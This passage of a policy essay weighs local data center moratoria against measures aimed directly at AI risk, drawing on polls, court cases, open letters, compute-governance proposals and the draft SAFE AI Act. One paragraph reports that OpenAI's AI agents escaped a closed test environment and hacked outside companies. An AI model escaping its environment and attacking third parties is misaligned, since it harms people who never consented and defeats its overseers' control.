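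AI regulation is popular too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 68 percent of Americans, including 58 percent of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. But Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, found that only 16 percent named AI as a policy priority, against 60 percent for inflation and the cost of living. Debates about future models also usually don't give people a date and a reason to turn up, as a rezoning hearing does.

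Legitimacy also depends on the reasons for a decision. Residents who vote to keep a data center out of their town are making a decision about the town. An AI safety group can cite the vote as a sign that people want more control over the industry, but it can't fairly claim that the residents voted to limit the training of AI models.

### When each pause would end

Suppose a company wants a 1 GW site to train a model that could take over much of the company's AI research. In Ireland, it would have to supply its own power plants and renewable electricity. In Ohio, it would have to pay for most of the power it reserves, and in southern Johor, it would have to cool its computers without the state's water. A rich company could meet all these requirements and still train the same model.

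| Restriction | What ends it | Does the condition concern AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical county moratorium | New zoning rules, or the end date | No |
| Dublin's connection refusals | A policy under which developers bring their own generation | No |
| AEP Ohio's halt | A tariff for large data centers | No |
| New York's permit pause | An environmental impact statement | No |
| Texas's pauses | Audits of electricity and water use | No |
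| Hawley's federal moratorium | A law guaranteeing that electricity rates won't rise | No |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Laws on AI safety, jobs, utility bills, the environment and local consent | Partly |
| 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | Yes |

The last row comes from an open letter by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter described it. The letter's condition could keep a prohibition in place no matter how clean or quiet data centers became.

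Many developers already plan to meet the most common demand, that they supply their own electricity. Meeting the conditions still takes time, so even a rule about turbines can slow a company down, but the delay does not depend on whether anyone has made its AI models safe.

A moratorium with an indirect condition can last much longer if the developer can't meet the condition alone. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. No utility could arrange that, and the federal government never opened a permanent repository, so the moratorium lasted for decades. The Sanders bill works similarly, because only Congress could pass the laws that would end its moratorium. A developer can meet a county's demand for quieter fans on its own, so that demand can't block construction in the same way.

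Companies might also persuade the public to end a pause early. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported that companies could weaken support for statewide moratoria by committing to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental effects.

Some opponents would accept a local data center in return for money. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults, asked those who did not support a local data center how large a tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. If half of the non-supporters accepted, nearly 60 percent of residents would support the data center. The industry could easily afford this. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost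 $240 million, or 0.8 percent of Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost of a gigawatt of AI computing. However, people may react differently to a real offer, which could look like a bribe.

### What opponents of data centers say they want

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers for AI in their local area. In April, Gallup asked a web panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Only 14 percent gave negative views of AI itself, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

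Navigator, a progressive polling project, got a similar answer in September. According to Boudreau, 44 percent were most concerned about energy use and utility costs and 38 percent about water, while 24 percent were concerned about secrecy and residents' lack of a say.

University of Virginia researchers reached a different conclusion after running a randomized experiment that compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) says that people judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but that their views of data centers reflected their judgment of the AI industry as a whole.

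The wording of the questions could explain some of the disagreement. In the institute's June survey, researchers listed five factors, including AI development, and close to 80 percent of respondents said that all five had influenced them. When the same survey asked opponents to explain their views in their own words, the most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". AI seems to matter to many people even though it isn't the first thing they mention. People who dislike the AI industry may also be angry about jobs or the power of large companies without necessarily fearing a loss of control over future models.

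The Annenberg survey gives another reason to doubt that fear of AI is the main cause of local opposition. In June and July, 61 percent of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in the spring, though expectations of AI had barely changed. Only 29 percent of frequent AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of nonusers, yet the two groups opposed local data centers at similar rates, 60 and 64 percent. If fear of AI were the main cause, those rates should differ more.

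The published totals also put limits on how far the two groups overlap. If 61 percent of adults oppose local data centers and 68 percent want more AI regulation, at least 29 percent must hold both views (61 + 68 − 100), which is nearly half of the opponents. But only 39 percent expect AI's effect on the country to be negative, so at least 22 percent of adults, or more than a third of the opponents, oppose a local data center without expecting a negative effect on the country.

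People can also want AI regulated without wanting it to slow down. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) gives results from a CNBC poll for supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55 percent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, 27 percent favored a pause, and 40 percent opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home. Even if everyone who favored a pause also opposed a nearby data center, nearly a third of those opponents would not have favored a pause. Democrats may well differ, since 80 percent of them opposed a nearby data center.

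Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, surveyed 6,872 registered voters nationwide in May and found that 49 percent supported a moratorium on new data centers, while 16 percent opposed one. Only 8 percent of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) takes this as evidence that data centers have become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. But people who live far from any data center may also worry that the next one will raise their electricity bills.

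A slowdown in AI development may have enough public support without the local opponents of data centers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of the voters in a September poll thought AI was moving too fast. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who oppose a data center whether they would still oppose it if it used no local water, made no noise and lowered their bills. Those who said yes would be the most likely allies for a campaign to slow AI.

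### Pretext and open coalition

Courts do not always investigate whether a legislature's stated reasons are its real ones. Utilities challenged California's nuclear moratorium by arguing that the state's real concern was nuclear safety, which federal law reserves to the federal government to regulate. California replied that plants with nowhere to send their waste could become an expensive burden. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted the economic reason and declined to search for the legislature's true motive. A state moratorium backed by good evidence of grid strain would probably survive a similar challenge, even if some legislators voted for it because they feared AI.

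Agencies have less freedom to act on unstated reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped a federal department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave was "contrived". State courts apply their own rules to state agencies, but a permit pause could face a similar challenge if internal emails showed that officials were concerned about AI and used water as an excuse. Minnesota's supreme court requires good faith in a local moratorium, which a county would have trouble showing if it kept extending a water study in order to stop AI.

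Federal preemption gives advocates a reason to hide that they want to limit AI. If Congress overrode state AI laws but left siting rules alone, a rule openly aimed at AI would be easier to challenge than one about noise. But hiding the motive is a poor defense, because records of public hearings could reveal it, as could county emails, which a developer's lawyers can demand.

Voters can object to a group's misleading arguments even when a court can't. A simple test of whether an objection is sincere is whether the group would drop it if the developer fixed the problem. Suppose a group tells a council that a project will drain the town's wells, and the developer switches to a closed cooling loop. If the group then finds another reason to object because it wanted to stop AI all along, it has misled the council, and residents who relied on its evidence have good reason not to trust it again.

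In an open coalition, each member gives its own reasons and the others know what might make it leave. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards and independent audits of advanced AI. AI safety groups signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter stated that advanced AI posed catastrophic and possibly existential risks, so the signatories' aims were clear.

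Openness about AI safety motives can make a county measure harder to pass. A commissioner who wants a noise limit may not want to defend a claim about human extinction to residents, and a developer's lawyer will quote that claim to oppose the limit. AI safety groups could support the noise limit on its merits and make their case about AI to the state legislature or Congress.

### The argument over strategy

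Some AI safety advocates oppose the Sanders bill even though they share the fears behind it. They think companies would keep using their existing data centers and look for better algorithms, so a year-long freeze might delay the most capable models by only a few months. They also expect the bill to tie AI safety to weak claims about water and to left-wing populism, which could make later limits on AI harder to pass. They would rather build bipartisan support for domestic safety rules and an international treaty.

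The worry about partisanship looks weaker now than when Sanders announced his plan. Josh Hawley has called for a federal moratorium, and 54 percent of Republicans in the Annenberg survey opposed local data centers. The worry about weak claims is still reasonable, because a safety group that repeats a false figure about water is easy to criticize. But a group can support a moratorium without repeating every argument for it.

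A related objection is that a pause might only postpone progress. If factories kept making chips while construction stopped, companies could install the stockpile as soon as the pause ended, and AI might then improve faster than anyone could prepare for. The reply is that a pause gives researchers time for safety work. But a moratorium that ends when a local government adopts a zoning code does not ensure that anyone does that work.

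Other advocates want to join the local opponents. They think the public attacked data centers because that is where ordinary people have power, and that safety groups gain little by defending the buildings while asking for technical regulation. One proposal is to add AI clauses to local bans, such as a rule against releasing untested models in the county. Even if a court struck the clause down, the dispute would make people think about what an untested model is.

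That plan leaves the county to pay for the legal fight. Hill County, Texas, gave up even an ordinary moratorium when a developer sued. An AI clause outside a county's powers would give a developer another argument, and the court might strike down more of the moratorium than that clause. A separate advisory question on the ballot would raise the same issue with much less legal risk. Voters in nine places answered advisory questions about data centers in November, and a ballot could just as easily include a question on whether companies should have to test their AI models before release.

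Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* criticizes the moratorium from the left, calling it a "massive strategic blunder" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is meant to stop. It also asks the left to consider the effects on global justice. A moratorium could plausibly concentrate wealth because, when computing power is scarce, companies that already own data centers can charge more for it and the largest developers can outbid everyone else. The Sanders bill would also cut off chip exports to poorer countries that don't have laws like those it requires. The moratorium's supporters could answer that they want democratic control too, and that companies will resist it unless a freeze gives them a reason to bargain. Without a freeze, Jacobin's preferred solution would need some other way to put pressure on companies.

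Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) accepts that a pause can give a community time, but says officials have to use it to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate benefits for residents. It also warns that broad long-term bans could harm the digital economy. Its advice is good for a county, whose officials often can't get basic figures from a developer, but less useful to someone worried about advanced AI, because a town can't learn about the models inside a site by auditing its water use. Supporters of moratoria can also argue that companies had little reason to disclose anything until local governments began refusing them.

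Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, reject limiting computing power as a way to make AI safe. They work for the Abundance Institute, which favors rapid technological progress, and they argue that such a limit "rations progress through politics" and gives control to whoever issues the permits. In their view, people learn to make AI safe by building and using it. They say that three years have passed since the 2023 letter without the catastrophe it warned of, and that its signatories never proposed a workable system of governance to set up during the pause.

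Koopman and Frazier's point about permits is serious. Singapore's government now chooses which companies may build, and it gives extra weight to AI, so political control over computing power can favor what safety advocates want to limit. But surviving three years doesn't show that more capable systems will be safe. They also wrote that the problems so far were human failures, "not systems escaping human control". On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Koopman and Frazier could correctly answer that OpenAI found the problem by building and testing the system, but the hacked companies had not agreed to take part.

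They are also wrong that nobody proposed a system of governance, though they could reasonably question whether the existing proposals are feasible.

### Limits aimed at AI itself

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

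The statement supports having a way to slow AI development later, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. It expresses the fear that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can understand or control the results, in which case industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that companies and governments have to prepare this option in advance, because otherwise they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

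Critics raised three objections. Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The statement partly accepts this, since it says no company or country will slow down alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the company leaders who signed, "They could just stop." According to Axios, they don't because a company that slows down alone expects to lose to its rivals. OpenAI did pause its own training after the July hacking incident, so a company can stop briefly without an agreement. The third objection is that established companies want rules that would keep out new competitors. Rules that applied only above a very high level of computing power would reduce that problem.

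Any agreement would need a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once (Fortune, 2026). A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asks the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties check it. These proposals address the danger directly, but their weakness is roughly the opposite of a county moratorium's, since the employees know a great deal about AI but are not elected.

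Researchers have partly worked out how to verify limits on AI training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" for training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would keep a registry of advanced chips, and sellers would verify their customers. Some chips could stop after a set number of operations, or need a renewed license to keep running. Inspectors would check that companies had followed the rules. According to the paper, some of these measures are not ready, especially the changes to hardware.

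The paper mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run, and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible threshold for a cluster of chips. A B300 chip can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used in training, so the cluster threshold can be converted into power:

10²⁰ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 40,000 chips

40,000 chips ÷ 376 chips per megawatt ≈ 106 MW

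A much smaller site could still reach the ceiling for a single run. If the 7,500 chips in a 20 MW data center ran at 40 percent of their top speed, they would complete 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days. A 1 GW site would need about seven and a half hours. A megawatt threshold can therefore identify sites able to train a large model, but confirming that someone has done so requires a record of the computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would revise their ceiling regularly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

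*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would preserve access to current AI applications, whereas a halt on data centers also affects hospitals and banks that need ordinary computing. However, the agreement requires two rival governments to accept inspections, while a county can adopt a moratorium with only a majority vote of its commissioners.

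The draft SAFE AI Act would put similar powers into US law. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline in November, followed by a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The secretary of commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Computing power is one of the main resources, so the government could restrict it without stopping data center construction.

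Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. If AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase about sixfold in that time. Someone who supports the act could therefore also want a construction pause while the government prepares. The stronger reason for preferring the act is that, once the measures were in force, a company would have to satisfy the government about the model itself, which it could not do by generating its own power with a gas turbine.

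The act has one Republican sponsor and may not pass. But unlike a zoning moratorium or an employees' statement, it would have both an elected legislature's authority and a direct connection to AI risk.

### Putting AI conditions in a permit

Siting rules might include a few conditions about AI, such as a duty to report large training runs, but a county would struggle to impose that duty. Zoning conditions normally have to address the effects of using the land, and a training run affects the neighbors in the same way as any other heavy use of the computers. Amsterdam ran into this limit with its sustainability rules for data centers, and a reporting rule about AI models would be even further from the usual purpose of zoning.

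A county could still ask for the information in a negotiated agreement, as towns ask for money or local jobs. The developer would have to hold its tenants to the agreement too, because the company that owns a data center often doesn't train the models there. Few counties employ anyone who could check the answers. Counties can more easily publish facts they understand, such as the site's power limit, opening date and main tenant. Those facts would help outside researchers track frontier compute.

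Grid operators have a better reason to ask about training. Thousands of chips working on one model can start and stop together, which makes a site's power demand swing sharply. EirGrid already warns that such swings could threaten Ireland's grid. A grid operator could require a data center to report when it plans to run large training jobs and how much power they will draw. The stated purpose of this requirement would be the real one, and the reports would also provide useful information about AI development, though not about what a model could do.

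States can regulate AI companies directly, so they don't need to put AI rules into building permits. California's SB 53, the subject of the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), already requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. On December 7, 2026, a California legislator introduced a much stronger bill, SB 27. It would limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would leave room for such laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

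Congress has the clearest authority to require reports on training runs nationwide, and it could also give local officials a small part in enforcing that requirement. A federal law could require any data center above about 100 MW to register with an AI regulator, and a state could bar its counties from issuing a building permit without proof of registration. The regulator would judge the AI, and the county would only have to check a document, as it does when a project needs an air permit from another agency.
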